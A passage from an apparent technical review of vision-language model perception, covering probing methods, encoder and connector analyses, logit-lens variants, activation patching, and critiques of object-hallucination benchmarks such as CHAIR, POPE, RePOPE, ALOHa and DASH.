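where researchers learn W and b from labelled images. The language model in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL uses vectors of 3,584 numbers, so a probe for ten digits has 35,840 weights in W. With only 1,000 training photographs, it could fit almost any labels, including random ones. Only its accuracy on new photographs is informative.

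Even a probe that works on new photographs may have learned to do the task itself. A deep network can learn to recognise digits from raw pixels, so a deep probe's success shows that the encoder kept the information needed to identify the digit, but not that it made that information easy to read. A linear probe's success is better evidence that the information is easy to read, but its failure is weaker evidence that the information was lost. The control tasks described in the first section give some idea of how much a probe can learn on its own.

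A probe also detects only what it was trained to detect, so one trained on colours provides no evidence about shapes. In the linear baseline that Veikherman and colleagues used, every colour, material and shape needs its own classifier at every layer, so the method can't cover a value that has no labels.

Their bounds on the share of errors with unused evidence show how to allow for an unreliable probe. Let μ be the share of errors in which the model encoded the evidence, and let M = 0 mean that the probe finds none. The probe finds nothing in some of the errors without evidence, and it may also miss evidence in others, so

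$$P(M=0) \;\ge\; (1-\mu)\,P(M=0 \mid \text{no evidence}).$$

Nobody can observe the last probability directly. Veikherman and colleagues replace it with the probe's rate of finding nothing in images where they have made the evidence harder to see, for instance by blurring the object. Writing M₋ for the probe's result on those images gives the lower bound

$$\mu \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{P(M=0)}{P(M_-=0)} .$$

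For LLaVA-1.6, the probe found nothing in 15.6 per cent of errors. The published lower bound of 77.5 per cent implies that it found nothing in about 69 per cent of the degraded images. The bound holds only if the probe gives false positives no more often on images that truly lack the evidence than on the degraded images. This condition could fail if, for example, the probe reported yellow from a banana's outline when the colour was missing, and blurring removed the outline too.

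### What captions teach an encoder

CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA, learned by matching images with captions. For a batch of N pairs, with image vectors $u_i$ and caption vectors $v_i$, half of its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)} ,$$

where τ is a scaling factor. The other half matches captions with images in the same way. The loss is lowest when the score of image x with caption c is

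$$\frac{u_x\cdot v_c}{\tau} = \log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(c)} + \text{constant}.$$

If people would caption two photographs the same way, the best scores for both are the same. Someone who writes "a dog on a lawn" rarely adds which way the dog is facing, so the training gives the encoder little reward for preserving that direction, although it doesn't stop the encoder from doing so.

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched two large image collections for pairs of images that CLIP confuses. They selected pairs whose CLIP vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95, but whose vectors from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, had a similarity below 0.6. They called these CLIP-blind pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so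 guessing would score 25 per cent. People answered 95.7 per cent of the individual questions correctly. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini got more than 25 per cent of the pairs right.

"Blind" is too strong a word for what the method establishes. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still

$$\sqrt{2 - 2\times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

apart, which may be enough for another network to tell them apart. CLIP's training also compares one summary vector per image, whereas LLaVA receives the patch vectors, which can differ more. The search has a blind spot of its own, because it never proposes a pair that DINOv2 also considers similar.

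Tong and colleagues then tested how well ten CLIP-type encoders could match pairs of images to short descriptions. The table shows the percentage of pairs each encoder matched correctly, overall and for four of the nine kinds of difference.

| Encoder | Input side (pixels) | All | Orientation | Position | Text | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 224 | 19.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 53.3 |
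| OpenAI CLIP | 336 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| SigLIP | 224 | 37.8 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 66.7 |
| SigLIP | 384 | 37.0 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 66.7 |
| DFN | 224 | 39.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 66.7 |
| EVA02, 5 billion parameters | 224 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 66.7 |

Newer encoders did better, but larger images did not help. Most did best on colour, which captions often mention, and poorly on orientation and position. However, each kind of difference has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes a score by 6.7 percentage points. The task also uses the text half of each model, which may fail to distinguish "left" from "right" even if the image half preserves the direction.

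LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP are both built on CLIP, and their scores on the nine kinds of visual difference correlated with CLIP's at above 0.7. This fits the idea that the models inherit the encoder's weaknesses, but some differences may be harder for any model. A better test is to change the encoder's features and keep the rest of the design. When Tong and colleagues mixed DINOv2 features into LLaVA, it answered more questions about the image pairs correctly as the DINOv2 share rose to about 75 per cent. Its ability to follow instructions declined as the share increased.

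These pairs target an encoder from 2021, so an auditor of a current model would have to use that model's encoder to search for new ones. According to *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026), most VLMs still use transformer encoders. That study replaced the encoder while keeping the training recipe and connector design the same. VMamba, an encoder related to the Mamba design described earlier, improved localisation and remained competitive on general questions. Both the way an encoder processes patches and the captions it learned from can therefore matter.

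### What the connector changes

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, compared vectors before and after the connector in LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. Their first measure takes the k images whose vectors are closest to those of image x and calculates how many are still among the closest k afterwards:

$$R(x,k) = \frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x,k)\cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k} .$$

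On three sets of everyday photographs, the overlap was around 50 per cent for LLaVA and Idefics2 and around 10 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers also used the vectors to search for birds of the same species, and trained a separate network for each model to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output.

| | LLaVA | Idefics2 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors per image, before and after | 576, 576 | 576, 64 | 576, 144 |
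| Total numbers after, as % of before | 400 | 40 | 70 |
| Neighbours kept, bird photographs (%) | 40 | 39 | 8 |
| Same species in top five, before (%) | 21.8 | 30.8 | 11.7 |
| Same species in top five, after (%) | 17.2 | 25.3 | 26.4 |
| Reconstruction error on COCO | 0.09 | 0.80 | 1.07 |

A connector can change which images are nearest neighbours without losing information. Suppose one image has the vector (0, 0) and two others have (1, 0) and (0, 2). The nearest to the first is (1, 0). If the connector multiplies every first coordinate by three, the nearest becomes (0, 2), but dividing by three would restore the original vectors exactly. Qwen2.5-VL's connector kept only 8 per cent of the neighbours but made bird search more than twice as accurate, so it made the information about the birds easier to use.

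Reconstruction is a more direct test and can show where in the image the error lies. When asked for the fifth number in one photograph, LLaVA answered "18" instead of "8". Patches containing that number were among the ten with the highest reconstruction error, out of 576. On a set of questions from blind and partially sighted people, LLaVA was less accurate when the patches relevant to the answer had high reconstruction error.

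However, a high error may mean only that the reconstruction network learned badly, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. For LLaVA, they tried a simple network with 27 million parameters and a transformer with 40 million. On one dataset, the simple network had an error of 0.050 and the transformer 0.237, although both received the same vectors as input. The networks for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL were transformers, so their errors aren't comparable with LLaVA's.

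Qwen's figure is especially doubtful. Li and colleagues normalised the vectors before training. If the published errors are averages per number in the vector, as their size suggests, a network that always predicted the average vector would have an error of about 1. The network for Qwen did no better than that, which would also explain why its errors had no clear relation to the model's answers.

Even for the other two models, reconstruction error correlated only weakly with the quality of individual captions on COCO (−0.08 for LLaVA and −0.21 for Idefics2). The error also weights every number in a vector equally, so a well-reconstructed patch can lack the stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1.

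### Readable in the vectors, missing from the answer

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared what they could read directly from a vision encoder with what the full VLM answered. Each VLM combined the language model Vicuna with one of four encoders. Only the connector between them was trained, so each encoder was the same inside and outside the VLM.

In one task, low-level matching, the model sees two images of the same scene in different light or from different viewpoints. It must say which of four labelled dots in the second image marks the same place as a dot in the first. To read the answer from the encoder, Fu and colleagues compared the patch vector at the first image's dot with those at the four labelled dots and chose the most similar. The table gives accuracies in per cent for two encoders. "Blank" means the VLM received a blank image.

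| Task | DINOv2, vectors | DINOv2, VLM | DINOv2, blank | CLIP, vectors | CLIP, VLM | CLIP, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Matching object parts | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Matching parts by use | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Matching art styles | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
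| Finding the different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

The VLMs did far worse than direct readings of the encoders' vectors, and often little better than they did with a blank image. DINOv2's vectors gave the best readings in five of the six tasks, but the VLM built on it was not the best in any of them. Ranking encoders by the scores of the VLMs built on them can therefore be misleading.

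The comparison somewhat favours the direct readings, because they start from the exact coordinates of the dots, whereas the VLM must find the dots, read their labels and understand the question. For the depth task, Fu and colleagues also trained an extra network on another dataset, so some of the skill may be in that network. The other readings required no training, so no probe could have learned the task.

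The researchers then looked for the stage where the failure occurred. Readings for four of the tasks stayed about as accurate through the connector and nearly all of the language model's layers, though some fell sharply in the last layer. Adding as many as ten learned vectors to the prompt helped little. When the researchers trained one component at a time, training the language model produced the largest improvement on most tasks. So for these tasks, the connector preserved enough visual information, but the language model failed to use it.

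*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) examines the vectors the language model uses to attend to an image. Each visual token has a key, which determines how much attention it gets, and a value, which is the content passed to the tokens that attend to it. Neither depends on the question. The table compares the most accurate value vectors in LLaVA-OneVision with the connector's output and with SigLIP, the encoder that the model's own encoder was trained from. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

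| Task | Connector output | Best values in the language model | Original SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating object from background | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Outlining an object shared by several images | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Outlining an object from its class name | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Outlining an object from a description | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Matching object parts | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
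| Following an object through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

The original SigLIP beat the connector's output on every task, and on three it also beat the best results from the language model. Training the encoder as part of a VLM apparently made some visual information harder to read, but the connector could also be responsible, because Liu and colleagues measured the trained encoder's output only after it had passed through the connector. The language model's results are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best among all layers and attention heads.

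Visual information was most usable partway through the language model. Outlining objects worked best with values from layers 14 and 15, and matching worked best with values from layers 7 to 10. Performance on both tasks then fell, perhaps because later layers are used mainly to produce text.

For questions about art style, Liu and colleagues averaged the values for each image and chose the option most similar to the reference. In 33.3 per cent of the 234 questions, this method gave the right answer and the model gave the wrong one. They conclude that the model had the necessary information in these cases but its answers did not reflect it.

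This percentage includes lucky guesses. There were two options per question, and the model was wrong 46.2 per cent of the time, so tossing a coin would have been right in half of those cases, or 23.1 per cent of all questions. If the averaged values either identify the style or amount to a guess, the share k of the model's errors in which they identify it satisfies

$$46.2\,k + 23.1\,(1-k) = 33.3 ,$$

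which gives k ≈ 0.44. By this estimate, the model had readable information and did not use it in about 20 per cent of all questions. That is still a large share for one cause of error.

These studies seem to disagree about which component is at fault, but each used test cases that favour its answer. Tong and colleagues started from pairs that CLIP confuses, so they were bound to find weaknesses in the encoder. Fu and colleagues chose tasks that vision encoders were already known to do well, and Veikherman and colleagues asked about colours, materials and shapes, which captions often name. The results of these last two studies strongly suggest that language models fail to use available visual information, at least of these kinds.

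### Reading visual tokens as words

To answer a question, a language model multiplies its last vector by a matrix U, with one row for each entry in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to a visual token's vector h in any layer:

$$P(\text{word} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Uh) .$$

If "car" gets the highest probability at a patch showing a car, the token probably encodes a car. The logit lens requires no training, but Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models*, describe two problems with it. Some visual tokens have very long vectors, which produce extreme scores whatever the patch contains. The probabilities must also add up to one, so a higher probability for "cat" can lower the one for "kitten". They instead measure the angle between the token's vector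 h and the row for one word, which doesn't depend on vector length. When they used this angle to outline described objects with Qwen2.5-VL, the overlap with the correct areas was 66.2 per cent, compared with 63.2 for the logit lens.

Veikherman and colleagues built a probe that also uses the vocabulary, but it compares the ranks of words. For a yellow car, it counts how many competing colour words rank below "yellow" at the car's patches, then combines these scores across all layers. For object and attribute together, it separated present from absent evidence with an AUC of 0.95 in LLaVA-1.6 and 0.91 in Qwen2.5-VL, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

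In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) instead compared visual tokens with words in context. They ran about three million short captions through the language model and stored the captions' word vectors from eight layers. For each visual token, they then looked up the five most similar stored vectors. A patch on a clock tower might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

GPT-5 judged whether any of the five words fitted the image. Averaged over 15 VLMs and all layers, it accepted 68 per cent of tokens with LatentLens, 24 per cent with the logit lens and 32 per cent with a third method, which compares tokens with the language model's input vocabulary. The gap may be partly because visual tokens entering the language model most resemble word vectors from its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16, rather than those at its input or output. The low figures for the older methods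 therefore don't mean that most visual tokens lack recognisable content.

The 68 per cent figure also does not mean that the tokens preserve 68 per cent of the image. The judge could accept a word for something in the neighbouring patches or elsewhere in the image, or a word with an abstract association. The token for the last digit of the number plate, a 7, would count as interpretable if it matched "plate", even if it contained no information about that digit. The figure was lower for some widely used models, at 33 to 35 per cent for two with more than 30 billion parameters.

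An audit that translates tokens into words can find only things that have names. A dent of a particular shape or the exact bend of a wire may affect a token without changing its nearest words. LatentLens takes its captions from Visual Genome, the dataset that also supplied the vocabulary of the object detectors discussed earlier. Full captions can describe far more than the detectors' 1,600 object classes, but they still reflect what people thought worth mentioning. In a smaller test, using just 1 per cent of the stored vectors lowered the share of interpretable tokens only from 72 to 67 per cent, so adding captions of the same kind would probably not help much.

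The full list of scores may still contain the information. A language model usually has many more words in its vocabulary than numbers in each vector, so the complete list can determine the vector exactly. Auditors lose the unnamed detail when they keep only the few highest-scoring words.

Sparse autoencoders avoid choosing the words in advance. Researchers train one on many vectors from, say, a vision encoder, so that it can approximate each vector as a sum of a few learned directions $d_j$:

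$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j, \qquad \text{with most } a_j = 0 .$$

A direction might correspond to stripes or to a curved edge, even if no caption mentions it. A person then looks at the images with the largest $a_j$ and tries to identify what they share. This can reveal features that nobody thought to test, but rare features may not get a direction, and some directions may have no obvious meaning. The approximation also leaves out part of each vector, which could include information about a small digit.

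| Method | What it compares a token with | What an audit can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Words in the output vocabulary | Things without a name, content in early layers |
| Angle to one word | The word the auditor chooses | Anything the auditor doesn't look for |
| Ranks of competing words | The correct word and a list of alternatives | Values outside the list |
| LatentLens | Words in stored captions | Things that captions rarely describe |
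| Sparse autoencoder | Directions learned from other vectors | Rare features, features nobody can interpret |

### Changing the tokens

None of these readings establishes that the model uses what researchers find. To test this, they can change the vectors during processing, a technique called activation patching. Suppose a model answers correctly for both versions of the number plate. Researchers process the photograph with the 1, but at a chosen layer they replace some of its vectors with those from the photograph with the 7. They can measure the effect as

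$$E = \frac{P_{\text{patched}}(7) - P_{1}(7)}{P_{7}(7) - P_{1}(7)} ,$$

where $P_1(7)$ and $P_7(7)$ are the probabilities of answering 7 for the two unchanged photographs. If E is close to 1, the replaced vectors carried the difference and the model used it.

An E close to 0 is harder to interpret, because other tokens may hold a copy of the digit or the information may already have moved to the question's tokens. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, limited the layers in which text tokens could attend to visual tokens and found that the middle layers mattered most. The tokens of a request such as "describe the image" held a summary of the whole scene, while fine details came directly from the visual tokens in the relevant area. Replacing a visual token in a late layer may therefore have no effect even if the model used that token earlier.

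A model may also recognise something too late to recall facts about it, even though no visual information is lost. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues argue that the language model has to form a representation of the thing in the image before it can retrieve facts about it. *Seen but Unsaid* cites this as evidence of the timing problem.

Blocking tokens can show that some of them do harm. Liu and colleagues found keys that hardly varied across 1,000 images. When they stopped text tokens from attending to these keys in the last ten layers, LLaVA-OneVision's score on POPE rose from 78.1 to 81.2. The role of such keys depends on the layer, since blocking them in early layers made the model considerably worse.

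Researchers can also check a probe's diagnosis by intervening on the model. Veikherman and colleagues increased the language model's attention to the relevant object, which corrected errors twice as often when their probe had found the evidence as when it had not. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) reports that models often attend to the right area even when they answer wrongly, and that highlighting this area improves accuracy in four model families. But attention to an area doesn't show that its tokens contain the detail, since a model could attend to the number plate and still have no information about whether it ends in a 7.

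## Audits built on lists of objects

Most published tests of what VLMs perceive compare the model's captions or answers with a record of what each image contains, and don't examine internal vectors. The two best-known tests, CHAIR and POPE, usually take that record from COCO, which has 80 object classes. An audit that uses such a list has a fixed vocabulary, as an object detector does.

### How CHAIR scores a caption

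Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR to measure how often captions mention objects that aren't in the image. It has one score for mentions and one for whole captions:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}} .$$

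Here "objects" means only COCO's 80 classes. The software makes each word of the caption singular and uses a list of synonyms to match it to a class, so "player" counts as a person. A special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if annotators outlined it or if a human caption for the image mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call "table", and human captions leave out many visible objects.

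Suppose a model describes a beach photograph as "a dog and a surfboard next to a bench, with a jellyfish, a sandcastle and a lighthouse". Only three of the six things it names are COCO classes: the dog, the surfboard and the bench. If the photograph shows the dog and the surfboard but no bench, CHAIR_i is 1/3.

The score would still be 1/3 if the jellyfish, the sandcastle and the lighthouse were all invented, because CHAIR never checks them. If the model replaced the invented bench with an invented windmill, the score would fall to zero, although the caption would be no more accurate.

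Let e be the error rate among the mentions that the audit scores, c the share of mentions that it scores, and u the error rate among the rest. The error rate for the whole caption is then

$$E = c\,e + (1-c)\,u .$$

In the example, c = 1/2 and e = 1/3, so E could be anything from 1/6 to 2/3. A CHAIR score gives e but not c, so readers can't work out the width of this range from the score alone.

CHAIR also does not penalise omissions. A caption that reads only "a dog" gets a perfect score if the image contains a dog. AMBER, a newer benchmark used in *VIGOR* (2026), adds a score for how many of the annotated objects a caption mentions, but this score also depends on what the annotators recorded.

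CHAIR scores also vary with the prompt. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured a CHAIR_i of 10.5 per cent when they asked LLaVA for a short caption and 18.8 per cent when they asked for a brief description. The descriptions were about 40 per cent longer than the captions.

Researchers still use CHAIR in much the same way. *Look Carefully* (2026) follows the usual procedure of requesting detailed descriptions of 500 random COCO images and checking the descriptions for the 80 object classes. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) reports lowering CHAIR_i from 7.1 to 4.9 per cent for LLaVA-1.5, but all three models in that comparison date from 2023. *VIGOR* applies CHAIR to newer models that generate text by diffusion. None of these results shows how often today's leading models invent objects.

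### POPE's yes-or-no questions

Li, Du and colleagues designed POPE to avoid CHAIR's dependence on prompts and caption length. The auditor asks questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" and the model answers yes or no. The standard test uses 500 COCO images, with three questions per image about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent.

POPE has three versions, which differ only in the absent objects they ask about. Random sampling picks any absent COCO class. Popular sampling picks the absent classes most frequent in the dataset, and adversarial sampling picks those that most often appear with the objects in the image. For a photograph of a laid dining table with no knife, the three versions might ask about a giraffe, a car and a knife, respectively.

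The main score is F1. A model that always answers yes has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 66.7 per cent. Scores in the sixties can therefore mean that a model is not using the image.

With 80 classes and 500 images, there are 40,000 possible questions about whether an object is present. Each version of POPE contains 3,000 of them, or 7.5 per cent, and all three together contain at most 15 per cent. None of the questions tests where an object is, how large it is or how many there are.

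Li, Du and colleagues checked whether the answers matched the same models' captions. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 mentioned 5 of the 1,445 for which it had answered no. This shows that the models were consistent, but not that they were right, because a model that misses an object will probably both answer no and leave it out of the caption.

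Using a second dataset doesn't necessarily widen the vocabulary. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) supplements POPE with 9,000 questions based on Pascal VOC, but all 20 of VOC's classes are also in COCO.

### Corrected labels and new rankings

In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck the labels for all 500 images. Of the questions labelled "yes", 9.3 per cent had the wrong answer and 13.8 per cent were ambiguous. Of those labelled "no", 1.7 per cent had the wrong answer and 4.3 per cent were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and had overlooked people behind glass.

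Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. The table shows F1 averaged over the three versions, in per cent, with each model's rank.

| Model | F1, original labels | Rank | F1, corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 | 1 | 91.3 | 10 |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0 | 2 | 94.1 | 3 |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 | 3 | 94.2 | 1 |
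| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama) | 89.3 | 7 | 89.8 | 16 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 | 12 | 94.1 | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4 | 14 | 92.9 | 4 |

The top 12 models were originally within 1.4 points of one another, so small changes were enough to reorder them. Some yes answers about objects that weren't there had counted as correct under the original labels. Models that answered yes less often generally gained the most. InternVL2.5-26B answered yes to 54 per cent of the original questions and InternVL2.5-78B to 44 per cent.

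POPE's wrong labels still distort results for newer systems. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a system that decides whether one view of an image is enough to answer a question. Of the answers it accepted after one view, 234 counted as wrong under POPE's original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong. Problems with the labels thus accounted for about three quarters of the apparent errors.

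### When the model and the audit share a vocabulary

Corrected labels still cover only 80 classes, which is a particular problem if the model was trained on the same classes. A model trained mainly on COCO is trained most on the objects the audit scores, so its error rate on other objects, u, is probably higher than e. If neither the training data nor the audit includes jellyfish, the model can fail on every jellyfish and still get an excellent score.

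A model can also learn the annotators' mistakes. If annotators label parsley as broccoli in both the training and the test images, a model that copies them is marked correct, and its agreement with the labels looks like accurate perception.

There is good evidence that training and test data overlap. Li, Du and colleagues note that most of the instruction data for the models they tested came from COCO. They found that, for four models, 42 to 55 per cent of the hallucinated objects in an average image belonged to COCO's ten most frequent classes. They conclude that models tend to invent objects that are common in their training data. But their method could only detect invented objects from COCO's 80 classes. If the models also invented objects outside those classes, such as lighthouses, the true share from the ten most frequent classes would be lower.

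Sometimes the overlap is deliberate. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a VLM on about 160,000 POPE-style questions about the 80 classes and reports higher accuracy on POPE. This gain could come from better perception or from practice with the list. The method also improved POPE accuracy when the model trained only on finding described objects, which makes practice alone a less likely explanation, though those training photographs also come from COCO.

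Evidence that overlap inflates scores is weaker. Rohrbach and colleagues compared Neural Baby Talk, a captioning model whose detector was trained on COCO, with a model whose detector was trained on Visual Genome's much longer list. Hallucinated objects appeared in 7.4 per cent of Neural Baby Talk's captions and 8.3 per cent of the other model's, although Neural Baby Talk did worse on the usual measures of caption quality. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that the matching vocabulary may explain this, but the difference is small and the models also differ in other ways.

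In a second test, with new combinations of objects, the rate rose for nearly all models but fell to 6.2 per cent for Neural Baby Talk. Rohrbach and colleagues attribute this partly to its detector having seen the test images during training. This is better evidence that overlap can lower an error rate, though it concerns shared images rather than a shared list of objects.

The corrected POPE labels allow a rough check of whether models have copied COCO's mistakes. In the random version, InternVL2.5-26B said yes to 60 of the 1,500 objects that COCO lists as absent, or 4 per cent. COCO also wrongly lists about 139 objects as present. The change in the model's false positives implies that it said yes to between 51 and 75 of these, or 37 to 54 per cent. For Ovis2-4B, the range is 18 to 35 per cent. Both models repeated many of COCO's errors, but they may not have learned them from COCO. A scooter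 looks much like a motorcycle, so a model that had never trained on COCO might make the same mistake.

A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would be to train the same model on two different lists of objects and audit both versions with both lists. If each version did better on its own list, the shared vocabulary would be the likely cause. For current models, which learn from far more than COCO, the claim that a shared vocabulary hides errors is still supported mainly by argument rather than experiment.

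The list can also limit tools meant to catch errors. *MetaToken* (2024) describes a program that flags hallucinated objects in captions and takes its training labels from CHAIR. The program therefore gets no labelled examples of hallucinated objects that are missing from CHAIR's list, such as lighthouses.

### Scoring without a fixed list

A longer list of objects can reduce the problem. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) applied CHAIR to nocaps, but still needed a predefined set of categories. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to extract every visible object from a caption and from the human reference captions. A detector trained on COCO adds more reference objects. ALOHa then pairs each object in the caption with a reference object to maximise the total similarity in meaning. A low similarity suggests a hallucination, and the lowest one becomes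 the caption's score.

Petryk and colleagues tested whether ALOHa and CHAIR could identify the wrong object in captions known to contain errors. The captions from FOIL and nocaps-FOIL have one object swapped for a similar one, while those from HAT have errors that experts marked. The figures are percentages of captions.

| Test | Images from | CHAIR | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL | COCO | 79.0 | 40.0 |
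| nocaps-FOIL | nocaps | 14.4 | 45.2 |
| HAT | COCO | 6.7 | 20.3 |

CHAIR found 79.0 per cent of the errors in FOIL but only 14.4 per cent of those in nocaps images, which is direct evidence that it depends on its list of objects. FOIL was the ideal case for CHAIR because its creators swapped COCO objects, which are on that list. Unfamiliar objects don't explain the whole fall, though, because CHAIR found only 13.5 per cent of errors even in nocaps images that show familiar COCO objects, perhaps because of the particular words used in the swaps.

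ALOHa depends on what people chose to mention in the reference captions. If the beach photograph contains a jellyfish that no reference caption mentions and the detector has no class for, ALOHa may treat a correct mention of it as invented, whereas CHAIR would ignore it. Removing the detector lowered ALOHa's result on HAT only slightly, from 20.3 to 19.6 per cent. ALOHa also removes duplicates and turns plurals into singulars, so it can't detect the error when a caption mentions five dogs and the image shows two.

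OpenCHAIR replaces COCO's images as well as its list. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, explains that OpenCHAIR's developers generated images from captions that mention a wide range of objects. A language model judges whether each object in a new caption is real, hallucinated or uncertain. *AdaIAT* (2026) gives the score as

$$C_O = \frac{\text{hallucinated}}{\text{hallucinated} + \text{real}} .$$

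If the judge labelled three of the six things in the beach caption real, one hallucinated and two uncertain, the score would be 1/4, and a third of the things would again be unscored. The image generator may also have left out something in its caption or added something the caption didn't mention.

Other audits use models as judges. *OPERA* (2023) has GPT-4 compare descriptions with Visual Genome's object annotations, so the judge may reject a true detail that no annotator recorded. *Less is More* (2024) uses FaithScore, in which ChatGPT and a vision model called OFA check individual statements against the image. OFA has its own visual front end and may be unable to distinguish a 7 from a 1 on a distant number plate, in which case it can't reliably judge a model that reads the plate correctly.

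### Searching for hallucinated objects

CHAIR and POPE also start from a fixed set of images. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) instead searched billions of web images for ones in which a VLM reports an object that isn't there. It used 380 object classes, including COCO's 80.

For each class, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead a VLM. An image generator turned each description into a picture and then adjusted it to minimise

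$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_{\text{VLM}}(\text{yes}) - \log\bigl(1 - p_{\text{det}}(\text{object})\bigr) .$$

The first term is small when the VLM answers that the object is present, and the second is small when a separate detector, OWLv2, does not detect it. Augustin and colleagues then searched for real images similar to each picture and kept those in which the VLM answered yes and OWLv2 did not detect the object. Finally, they searched for images similar to the ones they had kept, to check that the error was systematic.

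This search and a simpler one based only on the descriptions together produced more than 950,000 images for three VLMs. One version of LLaVA-NeXT reported a dam in pictures of orange leaves and cartoon frogs, which an auditor probably wouldn't have thought to test.

People checked 3,800 of the images found for PaliGemma, one of the VLMs. The supposedly absent object was visible in 5.2 per cent of them, and 7.8 per cent were ambiguous. By comparison, of the 137 cases in which PaliGemma had apparently hallucinated an object on POPE, the object was visible in 25.5 per cent, and 22.6 per cent were ambiguous.

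DASH discards every image in which the OWLv2 detector reports the object, so it never finds cases where the VLM and the detector make the same mistake. The human check included only images that DASH had kept, so it can't measure how many such cases there are.

Augustin and colleagues also built a smaller test, DASH-B, from images that misled two further VLMs. PaliGemma2-3B correctly answered "no" for 97.3 per cent of absent objects on POPE but only 40.9 per cent on DASH-B. For LLaVA-OneVision, the figures were 95.8 and 60.1 per cent. These results show that a model can score nearly perfectly on POPE and still make many systematic errors. The DASH-B images were chosen to be hard, so the lower scores don't measure how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use.

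Training PaliGemma on other DASH images raised its accuracy on DASH-B from 56.4 to 68.0 per cent, while its accuracy on POPE fell from 87.2 to 86.4 per cent. An auditor who used only POPE would have missed the improvement. The two tests differ in their images and object classes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the object list.

PaliGemma's results also depended on the wording of the question. Its original training had included similar questions about objects in the OpenImages dataset. On DASH images, it wrongly answered yes 72 per cent of the time on average across 11 wordings, but only 31 per cent of the time when the wording was close to its training questions. Training on an audit's question format can therefore improve a model's score without making the model equally reliable when users phrase the question differently.

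The vision encoder matters too. Augustin and colleagues compared two VLMs with the same language model but different encoders. DASH images misled the CLIP version 60 per cent of the time and the SigLIP version 43 per cent. The SigLIP version also recognised fewer of the objects that were present, 77 per cent compared with 83, so part of its advantage may come from answering yes less often.

### Attributes, relations and counts

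A model can name every object correctly and still get their colours, positions or number wrong. Several benchmarks test these properties. According to *MaskCD* (2025), AMBER covers attributes and relations as well as objects, and does not use a language model as judge. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) uses MME-Hall, which adds questions about number, position and colour.

These benchmarks also depend on what people recorded. *H-POPE* (2024) extends POPE's questions to attributes and discusses a dataset that combines attribute annotations from six sources, including Visual Genome and COCO's captions. Such sources contain many mentions of red cars but probably few descriptions of the spacing between letters on a sign.

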